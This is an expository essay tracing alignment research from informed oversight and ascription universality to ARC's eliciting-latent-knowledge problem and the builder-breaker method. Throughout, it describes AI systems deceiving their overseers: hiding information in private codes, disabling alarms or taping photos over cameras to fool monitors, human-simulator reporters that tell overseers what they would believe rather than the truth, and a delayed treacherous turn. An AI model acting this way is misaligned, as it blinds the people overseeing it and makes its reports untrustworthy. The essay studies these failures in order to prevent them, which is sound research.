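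The agent has a reason to cheat because its second goal is to hide the sensitive variable in the records so that its own network can still read it. That network also serves as an explanation, because the overseer can run a copy of it to see how much information about the variable remains. The agent chooses how much random noise to add to the copy before handing it over, so the amount of noise measures how honest the agent is.

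Saunders expected the agent to find a code that it could read but the overseer could not, though this might depend on how much weight each goal gets. Saunders reported no results. The design assumes that everyone knows in advance which variable matters and that the overseer can run the explanation without understanding it. An overseer of the novelist or the cat painter might not know what to look for.

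### Finding the arguments against an action

The commenter on Arbital's entry who asked how to elicit arguments against an action also warned about rewarding A for them. If A also chooses the action, it will choose actions that come with a lot of information to reveal, as it did when it copied and then confessed. Rewarding C instead avoids this problem, but C may not be able to find the arguments.

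In Saunders's most general version of improbable oversight, B reads a randomly drawn string of text, and the action counts as forbidden if the string makes B think worse of it. Most strings would be garbage, which B could ignore. But Saunders notes that the set of all strings of a given length may include some very strange ones, such as a string that convinces B that every safe action is forbidden. B would need some way to tell true arguments against an action from merely persuasive ones.

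## How did the problem become one of knowing everything the agent knows?

In early 2019, Christiano published a second post on the problem, "Informed oversight". His main example was an agent that defends a computer system from attackers. The overseer can watch every bit that crosses a network connection and still learn almost nothing, because an attack and harmless traffic are both long strings of ones and zeros. To train the agent not to cause trouble, the overseer must be able to detect any trouble the agent causes deliberately, and even a small gap in the overseer's understanding could hide an attack.

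In 2016 Christiano had assumed an overseer stronger than the agent. Now he wanted to know how to get one, and the strength that mattered was knowing everything the agent knows. This is hard because gradient descent adjusts the agent until its actions turn out well, giving it whatever reasoning helps. The overseer can study the same data, but nobody can guarantee that it will find the same patterns the agent uses.

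### Wei Dai's objections

The cryptographer Wei Dai told Christiano that it had never been clear why an AI needed to create original art. Dai found the security example more motivating but still didn't see the problem. He asked why the overseer couldn't give a low score to any action it didn't understand. The agent would then be no better than its overseer, he argued, but amplification could improve the overseer later.

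Christiano replied that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover. By the time amplification has produced an overseer that understands one of them, the agent will be capable of more sophisticated actions that the overseer doesn't understand. In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he gave the example of an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and supports it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse, but a policy of refusing permanently rules out many things the AI could do. An AI restricted this way would not be competitive with one that wasn't. It's also unclear which actions the policy would allow, since almost any action has some consequences the overseer understands and others it doesn't.

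Dai asked why the overseer couldn't just approve an action after seeing that it had good results. This would keep the agent competitive but make it dangerous. If the overseer gives a high reward whenever there seems to have been no attack, the agent will look for actions that make the overseer think there was none, such as disabling the alarm. An agent assigned to acquire resources could likewise convince its owner that they had resources they didn't have.

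Dai also suggested having the agent explain the rationale for its action. Christiano answered that rewarding an agent for convincing the overseer doesn't obviously reward good behaviour, even if the agent can offer an explanation. Another participant imagined an agent that searches for plans that serve a malicious goal and have a normal-looking explanation. Dai replied that further training should favour similar agents that care a little more about approval and a little less about the malicious goal, until that goal disappears. The participant agreed in theory, but said that in practice reinforcement learning doesn't reliably find the best agent.

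Dai also pointed out that people run the same risk when they decide for themselves. Someone with an imperfect attack detector might try various defences, by chance find one that blinds the detector, and then use it everywhere because the attacks seem to have stopped. Christiano had said that people who make sophisticated decisions understand why those decisions work, unless they got lucky or ran a very powerful search. But he accepted that people often trust an action because similar ones have worked before, which Dai found hard to reconcile with the first claim.

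A search over more actions is more likely to find one that blinds the detector. Suppose one action in a million does this. A person who tries 100 actions has about a 0.01% chance of finding one. A search through 10 million actions will find about ten, and all of them will appear to have stopped every attack.

### What it means to know everything

In *Towards formalizing universality* (January 2019), Christiano tried to define the kind of overseer he needed. He called the required property "ascription universality", an awkward name he chose partly to show that the definition was preliminary. The definition has to specify what a program believes, and then what makes one set of beliefs better than another.

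Ascribing beliefs to the overseer is easy, because one can ask it questions and take its answers as its beliefs. This doesn't work for an agent that might conceal something, so Christiano allows many other ways of ascribing beliefs to a program. If a program plays chess, one can assume it is trying to win and work out what it must believe about the position to choose its moves. If a program outputs 1 for some number and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, one can say it knows the number is prime. One can also ascribe beliefs to just one part of a program.

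These methods will often disagree, and Christiano doesn't pick one. Instead, he requires the overseer to do better than the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to the agent. A method is reasonable if it doesn't supply the knowledge itself. A program that answers "yes" to every question will answer "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but anyone who concludes that it knows the theorem has supplied the knowledge themselves. Christiano says that what counts as reasonable is the biggest source of informality in his definition, and he explains it through examples. He can be generous about which methods count, since crazier beliefs are easier for the overseer to beat.

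The overseer cannot meet a requirement to be more accurate than the agent about everything, because true information can be misleading. In the bathroom example, someone who has seen the stain on the ceiling is better informed, but is further from the truth in the 70% of stained bathrooms that have no leak.

Christiano therefore defines "better informed" by whom we would trust. Let E stand for our own expectations, E_B for the overseer's, and E_A for the expectations that some reasonable method ascribes to the agent. The overseer *epistemically dominates* the agent if, for every such method,

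E[X | Φ(E_B, E_A)] = E[ E_B[X] | Φ(E_B, E_A) ]

Here X is any quantity that stays within fixed limits, and Φ is any suitably simple piece of information about what the overseer and the agent believe. The left side is our best guess about X once we have that information, and the right side is our best guess about the overseer's guess.

Suppose we want to know whether there will be an attack tonight. The overseer puts the chance at 10%, while the beliefs we ascribe to the agent imply 90%. If the overseer dominates the agent, we should settle on 10%, because we expect the overseer to have already considered whatever made the agent so confident. If learning the agent's figure would raise our estimate above 10%, the overseer doesn't dominate the agent.

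This definition depends on who "we" are. We would not defer to an overseer that lacked something we knew, so a universal overseer must also know everything we know. Christiano notes that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from his perspective unless he believes Alice knows everything he does. He would have preferred a definition based on justified belief, but didn't know how to define that.

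The definition also doesn't require the overseer to be right, so we might trust an overseer whose arguments are persuasive but wrong. Christiano defends this by arguing that people work on AI safety because they have reasons to expect something bad to happen. A technique that removes those reasons deals with the original concern, although something bad may still happen for reasons nobody has thought of.

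No single overseer can dominate every program, because some program will always be more sophisticated. Christiano therefore matches each program with an overseer, ideally one that is only slightly more powerful. In the idealized version, the overseer depends only on how complex the program is, and it optimizes perfectly. It might be a human judge listening to two flawless debaters, with longer debates for more complex programs. In the practical version, the overseer optimizes imperfectly but can use the program itself as a hint. For example, if the program is the training of a neural network, the debaters might share the network's parameters and internal calculations throughout training. Christiano did not expect a practical version to be universal unless the matching idealized one was, and he thought none of his practical suggestions would work without additional ideas.

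### Why a universal overseer would be enough

If such an overseer exists, Christiano has a semi-formal argument that it solves informed oversight. The overseer rewards each action a with its own estimate of how good the action is:

r(a) = E_B[U(a)]

Suppose the agent chooses action a₁ over action a₂. If it always chooses the action with the higher reward, then r(a₁) > r(a₂), so the overseer expects a₁ to be better. Now let X in the definition of dominance be the difference U(a₁) − U(a₂), and let Φ include the overseer's ranking:

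E[U(a₁) − U(a₂) | Φ] = E[ E_B[U(a₁) − U(a₂)] | Φ ] > 0

We should therefore also expect a₁ to be better, whatever else we learn about the agent's beliefs. In the earlier essay example, if the agent knows that its polished essay is a copy, a universal overseer knows it too and gives it 0.10 instead of 0.70, so the agent no longer benefits from copying.

The argument closely resembles the one from 2016, in which the agent could not predict the overseer's mistakes. Here, we can't predict them either, even if somebody tells us what the agent believes.

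The argument assumes that the reward is the overseer's estimate of U and that the overseer is universal with respect to this agent, which is the hard part. It also assumes that the agent always picks the action with the higher reward, which rules out distribution shift, a change in the kinds of situation the agent faces after training. For instance, an agent might behave perfectly in training but turn on people when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. An overseer that knew everything the agent knew might still miss the danger, because the agent need not know in advance that it will do this. Christiano treated this as a further problem, and proposed training a second system to search for situations in which the agent would behave unacceptably.

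The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, drawing on points by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, found a difficulty with ascribing beliefs. If an AI worked out how to deceive its programmers, an overseer that knew what the AI was thinking would discover the plan. But a lookup table listing the AI's output for every situation would deceive people just as effectively, and it would contain no reasoning in which anyone could find a plan.

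A trained network can resemble a table, because training can search for outputs that score well and leave only the results of the search in the network's parameters. A powerful system that trains a simpler one to imitate it could have the same effect. One would then have to ascribe beliefs to the whole process that produced the agent. *Towards formalizing universality* allows for this, since it uses the training of a neural network as an example of a program the overseer might have to dominate. But this makes the overseer's job much harder. Hubinger warned that making the finished network completely transparent might not be enough if the training process remained opaque.

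### A simulation that knows who is happy

In the cases so far, the overseer scores the agent's actions. Christiano also applied universality to model-based systems, in which one component learns to predict what will happen, another evaluates the predicted outcomes, and a planner searches for actions that lead to good outcomes. The evaluating component has to find the things people care about somewhere in the predictions.

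Suppose the predictions come from a simulation of every atom in a room where Alice is sitting. In some sense the simulation contains the answer to whether Alice is happy, because it determines what she will do and say. But it represents only atoms, and none of its variables is labelled "happy". An overseer could learn the position of every atom without learning anything about Alice's mood.

Christiano suggested searching for "bridging" hypotheses, which connect facts about atoms to facts about people. A good one should explain things we already know. For example, a fairly simple rule for recognising happiness in arrangements of atoms gains support if it correctly identifies many occasions when we know somebody was happy. He hoped that finding such a rule would not be much harder than finding the simulation, because a simulation that predicts human affairs must already contain part of the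 connection between atoms and people.

It isn't clear that the simulation knows about Alice by Christiano's own standard. Under that standard, a reasonable method of ascribing beliefs shouldn't do the hard work itself, but finding the right bridging rule might be most of the work. Christiano acknowledged this fuzziness and assumed for the sake of argument that some reasonable method would ascribe the beliefs to the simulation.

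Other programs could be harder to interpret. One of Christiano's examples forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers that must satisfy constraints. Each row corresponds to an uncertain fact about the world, but nothing in the table shows which. If the forecasts are good, the other entries probably contain useful information too, and a universal overseer has to work out how to interpret them. Christiano was much more worried about opaque methods like this, which simply work, than about AIs that use reasoning to design other AIs.

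The plagiarist could tell the overseer what they were missing by naming the copied book, but there is no equivalent sentence for the simulation, whose calculations somebody has to translate into human terms.

### Honest answers and predicted answers

In 2021 Christiano turned to training the AI itself to do this translation. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (June 2021) describes the simplest approach. Developers train an AI to do a task, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world. They train it only on questions that people can answer reliably and hope it will answer the rest honestly.

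Christiano wanted the AI to tell him everything it knew about the world, rather than justify its decisions. If it buys a share because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger when somebody asks. If it expects the merger because the companies' executives have been in talks for a month, it should mention the talks too. In the 2016 problem, by contrast, the agent's report was meant to help an overseer judge one action.

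An AI could do well in this training either by answering honestly, which Christiano called the intended policy, or by working out which answers the training process would reward, which he called the instrumental policy. The simplest instrumental policy is to predict what a person would say. This gives the same answers as the intended policy when people know the truth, but different ones when they are mistaken. Christiano had the impression that many optimistic machine learning researchers expected sufficiently capable models to learn the intended policy, so he looked for the simplest case in which they might not.

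He had described two reasons for concern in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (May 2021). In his example, an AI watches several days of video and correctly predicts that somebody will blackmail Alice tomorrow, but conceals this because a person would not have noticed. One reason it might learn to do this is that the training data contains human mistakes. An AI that predicts people's answers reproduces those mistakes, so it scores better than an honest one.

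The other reason is that predicting people's answers may be simpler than answering honestly. Christiano illustrates this with the number of bits needed to describe each policy. Suppose the AI's model of the world takes about a trillion bits, and translating it into honest answers takes another 10,000. Predicting people's answers adds only 1,000 bits to the model, because the model already includes people. If training favours shorter descriptions, it will favour the dishonest policy.

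Christiano's proposed remedy was to make the honest translation pay for itself. Training would first learn half of the world model and both ways of answering, at a cost of N/2 + 11,000 bits. It would then fill in the other half, which includes how people behave, and keep only versions in which people's predicted answers match the honest ones on the training questions. If only one in 2^10,000 possible versions of human behaviour passes this test, the test saves 10,000 bits. The total is

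(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

This is as much as the dishonest policy requires, so at best the method produces a tie. To break the tie, Christiano suggested adding training questions that ordinary people get wrong and a more careful process gets right. He described the assumptions behind this step as "somewhat-heroic". *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up based on joint work with him, identifies many problems with the proposal and ways to patch some of them.

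The third post, *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* (June 2021), describes a similar failure that doesn't require the AI to have any other reason to model people. Suppose the AI and a person describe the world in different terms. The person sees some observations ω, such as a video, and forms beliefs P(s | ω) about the state of the world s. The AI forms beliefs P′(s′ | ω) in its own terms, and a function c translates them into the person's terms. For a question q, the two possible answers are

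IntendedAnswer = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω)))

HumanAnswer = Answer(q, P(s | ω))

If somebody has hacked a camera to show a cat, the AI's beliefs may include the hack. The first method translates those beliefs and gives the answer that the camera is unreliable. The second uses only what a person would infer from the video and gives the answer that there is a cat. The second method doesn't need c, which could be very complicated, so training might be more likely to produce it. ARC later called a model that answers in the second way a human simulator.

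Christiano didn't think his method from May would solve this version, though he wasn't very confident in his argument. One alternative used the fact that small changes should usually have small effects. If the hacking were slightly clumsier, a person would notice it, and the second method's answer would jump from "there is a cat" to "somebody has hacked the camera", while the honest answer would stay the same. But this approach required knowing which changes are small in the AI's own terms, and Christiano couldn't find a way to learn that.

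Christiano also wanted evidence from real systems, and in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (July 2021) he called for experiments on whether models that learn to answer honestly when people can check their answers will also do so when people can't.

These posts lead directly to ELK. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which came out of a week's work with Christiano on the mismatch problem, opens with a note that ARC's ELK report has made it obsolete. The connection to informed oversight is less explicit. When Christiano compared the naive strategy with his other work in June 2021, he mentioned amplification and the related method of imitative generalization, but not informed oversight. He came closest to linking the two problems before ELK had a name, when he described informed oversight in his discussion with Dai as figuring out everything an agent knows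 about how good a proposed action is.

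## What does the eliciting latent knowledge problem ask for?

The ELK report of December 2021 illustrates Christiano's question about honest answers with a story about a burglary. A building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. It has a camera and machinery for detecting and stopping thieves, but the machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates it.

### A vault that can fool its own camera

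Christiano and colleagues give the AI a predictor, a network that takes in the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People watch some of these predicted videos and rate them, and another model learns to predict the ratings. The AI then searches through a huge number of action sequences and carries out the one whose video has the highest predicted rating.

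For this to work, people only have to see whether the diamond is on its pedestal at the end. They don't have to understand the actions, so the vault can use plans that no person could have invented or even followed.

The diamond can appear to be on its pedestal when it isn't. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a plain-language account of the problem, gives the example of a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond to the camera lens. The video looks as good as it would if the vault had caught the thief, so the plan gets an equally good rating. An AI that helps with the photograph may be able to stop thieves, but the ratings never measured whether it did.

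The owner could install more cameras or send a guard to look. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are a good idea but don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat every sensor at once, and might include incapacitating the guard and writing the guard's report. They also dislike having to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system. It also wouldn't be enough for careful people to avoid building such systems, because somebody else will have a strong incentive to use the design if it works well.

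They would rather use what the predictor has already worked out about the photograph. If the owner could ask whether the camera shows what is really in the room and get an honest "no", the owner could reject the plan without knowing how the trick worked.

### The reporter

The reporter is the part of the system that answers the owner's questions. It is a second output, or "head", attached to the predictor, so it can use everything the predictor has computed. Networks with several heads are common. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares this to a chess program in which training rewards one head for making White win and another for making Black win, and both use the same understanding of the game.

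An appendix to the ELK report gives a more explicit design. The predictor summarises what is going on in a list of numbers, z. It makes one estimate of z from the start of the video and the actions, and another after it has also seen how the video ends. A further part of the network turns z into a prediction of the ending. Training minimises

KL( q(z | start, actions, end) ‖ p(z | start, actions) ) − log p(end | z)

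The first term measures how far the explanation after the event, q, differs from what the model expected beforehand, p. The second is large when z predicts the ending badly. This loss rewards the predictor for including the photograph in z, but not for encoding it in a form that anybody could recognise. The reporter takes z and a question as input, and people score its answer.

The ELK report's baseline is the naive strategy from Christiano's June 2021 post, which trains the reporter only on easy questions. During training, a weak AI operates the vault with plans that people can follow. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that anybody can tell. The owner then uses the trained reporter on the plans of a much stronger AI. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and the most natural way to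 answer questions may be to describe that understanding.

### What the two reporters compute

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a large Bayes net. The predictor sets the variables for the start of the video and the actions to their known values, infers the probabilities of all the other variables, and uses them to predict the end of the video. The people who label the training cases reason with a different net. They see the whole video and the actions, infer the rest, and answer each question using the relevant variables in their net.

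The goal is a reporter called the direct translator, which converts what the predictor has inferred into the variables people use. For example, the predictor might have a variable for every point in space that records what is there, while a person has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the diamond among those points and reports the matching value of the person's variable.

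The unwanted reporter, the human simulator, takes as input only the start of the video, the actions and the predicted ending. It fills in the person's variables with what the person would believe after watching the video, whereas the direct translator fills them in with what the person should believe.

Some made-up numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose the predictor has concluded that there is a 97% chance that a thief will take the diamond and leave a photograph over the lens. The direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the situations in which the diamond is still there and reports 3%. The human simulator starts from a predicted video of a diamond on a pedestal. If people think that thieves succeed on 2% of nights, and that one successful thief in a hundred could fake the picture without leaving a sign, the chance that the diamond is gone is

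0.02 × 0.01 / (0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 0.0002

so the human simulator reports that the diamond is 99.98% likely to be safe. There is nothing wrong with this inference. It is what a sensible person would conclude from the video, and that is why nobody who checks the answer against the video will object to it.

The ELK report also gives an example without cameras, set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor uses these rules and tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid, and they talk about objects such as "D", which has size 5 and moves diagonally. To estimate the probability that a D is at a certain place and time, the direct translator checks every history of the grid that the predictor treats as possible for the exact pattern of cells that makes up a D, then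 adds up the probabilities of the histories that contain it. The human simulator converts each history into the counts that people would see and infers which objects would best explain them, so it would give the same answer if a different arrangement of cells produced the same counts.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares two worlds with identical videos of the vault, where the diamond is still on the pedestal in the first and missing in the second. When asked whether the diamond is there, the human simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

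Researchers still use these names. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the distinction to language models. It tries to bring out their latent knowledge by training them under many standards of oversight, in the hope that they will generalise to an ideal evaluator.

### A tie that one wrong label can break

The training set consists of cases where people are confident that they know the answer. As an illustration, suppose they label 1,000 of them.

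| Labels | Direct translator's score | Human simulator's score |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One wrong because the video fooled the labeller | 999 | 1,000 |
| One wrong because of a typing error | 999 | 999 |

If all the labels are correct, the two reporters have the same loss, and it isn't obvious which one gradient descent would find. If even one video misleads the labeller, the human simulator has the lower loss because it copies the labeller's mistake, as Christiano had warned in May 2021. A typing error doesn't favour either reporter, because neither could have predicted it.

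Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved general results about the first two situations. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator doesn't have to be human. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable agent will be an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that doesn't favor any agent over an equally capable one may still produce an evaluation simulator. In their example, an engineer correctly labels pieces of code as working or broken. An agent could learn to predict either whether code works or what the engineer would say about it, and nobody could tell which until the code contained a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

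The theorem is narrower than the title of their paper suggests. It rules out any guarantee from strategies that select agents only by their behaviour and treat equally good ones as interchangeable. A regularizer that examines a network's internal computation can favour one of these agents over another, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded that information beyond behaviour seemed necessary.

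They mostly leave wrong labels aside, partly because the baseline strategy could fail even with perfect labels, and partly because any method that favoured the direct translator with perfect labels would still favour it if some were wrong. In the illustration, one misleading label adds 0.001 to the direct translator's average loss, if each wrong answer has a loss of 1. If training minimises the loss plus λ times a penalty, it still favours the direct translator as long as the direct translator's penalty is lower than the human simulator's by more than 0.001/λ. Nobody can say how accurate the labels need to be until somebody finds such a penalty.

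The scoring can also be more forgiving. A person might phrase a correct answer in many ways, and a reporter trained to match the exact wording has to learn how people think, as a comment under *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out. The suggested remedy is to show people two answers and penalise one only if it is unambiguously worse than the other. The discussion of *a problem and three ideas* also recommends comparing answers and judging only when the choice is a "slam dunk".

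Christiano and colleagues add that a second AI could point out ways the labeller might be mistaken, and that people could recheck or discard the few labels with an unusually large influence on the reporter. They think error rates as low as one in a billion may be achievable. That seems optimistic to me for cases that include deliberate tampering, although the labellers can skip any case they aren't sure about.

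### The formal statement

ARC's full statement of the problem starts from an ordinary system that somebody could train without trying to make it honest, which Christiano and colleagues call the unaligned benchmark. The benchmark consists of an architecture M with parameters θ, a loss L(M_θ), and a procedure that finds parameters θ* with a low loss. The loss could come from predicting video, matching human labels or earning reward.

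A solution has to supply two things. One is a modified architecture, M⁺, with the same inputs and outputs as M, except that after producing its usual output it can also answer a question Q in natural language. The other is a training procedure for M⁺ that needs a similar amount of computation. The solution succeeds if the trained model meets three conditions:

1. It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
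2. When nobody asks it a question, it gets about the same loss L as the benchmark.
3. When somebody does ask, it doesn't give an answer A that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer A′.

The first two conditions and the limit on training make the solution competitive. The ELK report says training should require only a little extra computation, and that this extra computation should ideally grow more slowly than the computation used by the benchmark.

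The third condition doesn't require the answer to be true. If the predictor has not detected that somebody swapped the diamond, the reporter can say that the diamond is safe and still meet the condition. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference between honesty and truth with a football referee who relies on linesmen that are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen are wrong, the referee is wrong too, but still honest.

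They also noticed that the ELK report never says to whom the knowledge is latent. They take it to mean hidden from whoever asks the question, and say an AI could know more than that person either by having information the person lacks or by drawing better conclusions from the same information. For example, a drone and its operator might both receive the raw readings from a laser scanner, but only the drone can calculate from them how far away a wall is. The vault is mostly an example of the second kind, since the owner could see the same footage and the same list of actions and still not spot the trick.

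Christiano and colleagues formally state the problem for a predictor because it is the simplest case. According to a footnote, the same statement applies almost word for word to an agent trained directly by reward, or to any other system trained by gradient descent that has picked up knowledge that lowers its loss.

### When does a model know something?

Everything in the third condition depends on the word "knows", which the ELK report leaves undefined. In its place, Christiano and colleagues list features that together strongly suggest that a model knew better. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph over the lens, and the reporter says that nothing is covering the lens. They would want to see that:

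- The question is unambiguously about something in the real world, both here and in the relevant training cases. "Is anything covering the lens?" has one obvious meaning.
- The two answers are very different, as "yes" and "no" are.
- The thing in question has effects that people can observe and roughly understand. People know what a covered lens does to a picture.
- The AI understands how people use the relevant words. It can predict what they would say about lenses and photographs, even in imaginary cases, and it would answer correctly where people could tell, if that lowered its loss.
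- The fact matters for the AI's own task. If nothing were covering the lens, the best prediction would be a video of an empty pedestal.
- Some feature of the AI's computation reliably goes together with the fact, and the AI gets a lower loss because it does.
- In this particular case, the AI's prediction scores much better than it would have if the lens had been uncovered, and the same feature is the reason.

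These features are evidence that a model knows something, but they don't define knowledge. A model could know something without having all of them, and Christiano and colleagues could imagine one that has them all and still doesn't really know. In a dispute, "the ultimate arbiter is human judgment". They didn't expect a formal definition until somebody solved the problem. They thought they could manage without one because every strategy they had considered failed in cases where nobody would doubt what the model knew.

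The last feature fits some questions better than others. With the photograph in place, the video looks the same whether or not the diamond is still there. The prediction would score just as well in either case, so it isn't clear that the AI "knows" the diamond is gone by this standard, even though it clearly knows about the photograph. Christiano and colleagues allow for "some kind of counterfactual" without saying which, so they could perhaps find one that works. This makes little difference to the owner, because learning about the photograph is reason enough to reject the plan.

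Friedl and colleagues define honesty using a causal model of the agent's beliefs, which is a diagram of variables and their effects on one another. An answer is honest if it gives the value that this model makes most probable, given what the agent has observed. The definition is precise, but it requires assuming that the agent and its developers use the same variables. It therefore doesn't cover the case where the vault's predictor represents the world as points in space while its owner thinks about diamonds.

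### Why narrow questions might be enough

The Alignment Research Center described the goal as honest answers to "straightforward" questions, meaning questions with an unambiguous right answer that the model knows. Christiano and colleagues call this narrow elicitation. The reporter has to say so if a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, but it may give any answer about whether the diamond is still the same one after somebody has replaced its atoms one at a time over many years.

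The reporter also doesn't have to explain anything beyond people's understanding. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a number between 1 and 10, and tiny machines in Bob's brain make him say 7. People have no better explanation for his choice than chance, so "chance" is an acceptable answer. But if the machines make Bob say that Paris is the capital of France, the reporter may not give the ordinary explanation that he learned it at school, because that is false here.

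Christiano and colleagues want to know why things look fine. People on camera may look healthy and happy because they are, because they are actors, or because the camera is pointing at a film of them. Somebody has to work hard to make a faked scene look real, and when that happens the reporter should at least reveal that the ordinary explanation is wrong.

Honest answers to simple questions could be enough to make a powerful AI safe, even though they don't settle what a good future would be. The ELK report proposes leaving that question to people in the future. An AI considers many possible plans, each leading to a slightly different version of its owner tomorrow. The owner uses the AI's honest answers to pick the version they would most trust to make decisions, perhaps because the others missed a meal or got hurt. That version picks among possible versions for the day after, and so on. After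 many steps, the last person in the chain judges what the AI should do now.

The AI has to predict all these choices, but Christiano and colleagues don't expect it to do so in detail. It mostly needs to keep people safe, acquire resources for them, and wait for them to decide what they want. Narrow questions cover safety well, because if it has become debatable whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

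The plan has a gap, which Christiano and colleagues discuss at length. Suppose somebody watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer designed to make them devote their life to making paperclips, and five years later they do. Nothing about their life looked wrong at any point, and the reporter had no false story to correct. The best answer in the ELK report is to compare this person with versions of them who happened to see other advertisements. If almost none of those versions want to make paperclips, the AI should treat the wish as suspicious. This requires the AI to answer questions about worlds that never happened, which may itself be an unsolved problem.

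I find this the least convincing part of the case for ELK, but the problem doesn't depend on it, because narrow questions would be the sensible place to start even if they weren't enough.

### Two kinds of difficulty

When it announced the report, ARC said the core difficulty was learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues call the case where this is the main obstacle "ontology identification". In this case, the predictor reasons in a fairly simple way, such as inference in a Bayes net, and its model corresponds to the human one, but nobody knows how.

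The usual example of a mismatch between an AI's concepts and people's is an AI that thinks about atoms while people think about solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but not very likely. An AI could also think at a higher level than people do, and make long-term predictions from principles of sociology that never refer to what any individual wants. They worry most about messy mismatches that people wouldn't recognise as either lower-level or higher-level thinking. Researchers can understand some of the computation inside a large language model, but much of it remains obscure. The obscure part may turn out to use familiar concepts, or some of it may have no short explanation in human terms.

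The other kind of difficulty, learned optimization, arises when the predictor does its own learning or planning. While predicting a video, it might train a small model of the objects in the room to simulate them faster. That model could have latent knowledge too, and an honest reporter would have to solve the same problem again to extract it. The reporter might instead train an inner reporter to give the answers people would give, which Christiano and colleagues call a meta-human-simulator. In another version, the predictor uses an internal model to plan its own reasoning. If it is powerful enough, it may detect whether a question could have come up in training, and answer differently when it couldn't have.

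Christiano and colleagues describe the two difficulties as kinds of counterexample, with no sharp line between them. They distrust research that assumes one is solved in order to study the other, because it might miss important problems. Still, nearly all of their report is about ontology identification. They treat it as the base case because they think researchers need some idea of what a solution to ELK is before they can work out how to make an inner learner use it.

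Friedl and colleagues simplified the problem differently, by assuming that there is no mismatch at all. Honest agents and evaluation simulators still tie, so a shared vocabulary isn't enough to make a model honest, but it would probably make the tie much easier to break. If the predictor already had a variable for whether the diamond is in the room, a reporter could read it off, and a penalty on complicated reporters would have a good chance of favouring the honest one.

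It is unclear how much of the problem would remain if ontology identification were solved. Christiano and colleagues were "very uncertain" whether ontology identification made up 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK or 5%. They had a rough idea of how to handle learned optimization but couldn't judge whether it would work.

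## Which solutions did the builder-breaker method rule out?

Christiano and colleagues tested ideas for ELK on paper, in a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a breaker, who describes a case where the training would go wrong. They go through eight strategies after the naive one and give the breaker's reply to each, though they say some of the replies are unfinished.

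### The rules

A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, which says how the predictor works inside and how people understand the world.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's case is implausible.

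In the last step, the builder can demand more details about the breaker's test case. If those details contradict each other, or if the strategy would have found the good reporter after all, the builder wins and the breaker needs a new test case. If the breaker wins, the builder can often revise the description of the good reporter before having to propose a new strategy.

To win, the breaker has to show that the model understood the question, gave a plainly wrong answer about something concrete, and knew the correct answer. The last part is easiest to show when the model correctly predicts how an event will change the camera image but answers that the event didn't happen.

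According to the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, the builder carries the burden of proof, so a failure counts even if it is possible but unlikely. But Christiano and colleagues don't consider a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", because they think ordinary regularization would get rid of it.

Rounds usually start with a vague idea, and the breaker tries to defeat every version of it at once. If that proves difficult, the builder fills in details, which gives the breaker something specific to attack. Both sides must be able to get more precise on request, just as a mathematician who gives an informal proof should be able to write out the formal one. The breaker can also test any proposal by supposing that the model picks whatever output minimises the loss, and then asking whether that output is honest. The Alignment Research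 Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls this "get what you train for".

### Better labels

The naive strategy uses labels from people who only watched the video, so the builder's first improvement is to get labels from someone who knows more. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then records what really happened.

Suppose a person could find a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and uses flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that any of them was used, and decides that the camera is fine. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the same wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the correct one.

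The breaker answers with a reporter that still uses the human model of the world, but uses more computation to check for all hundred flaws as well as it can. It misses flaw 9 only if the predictor missed it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so the training cases no longer favour the direct translator. The two reporters differ later, when the AI finds an attack based on facts about transistors that no human knows. The breaker's reporter won't find that attack with the human model, however much computation it uses.

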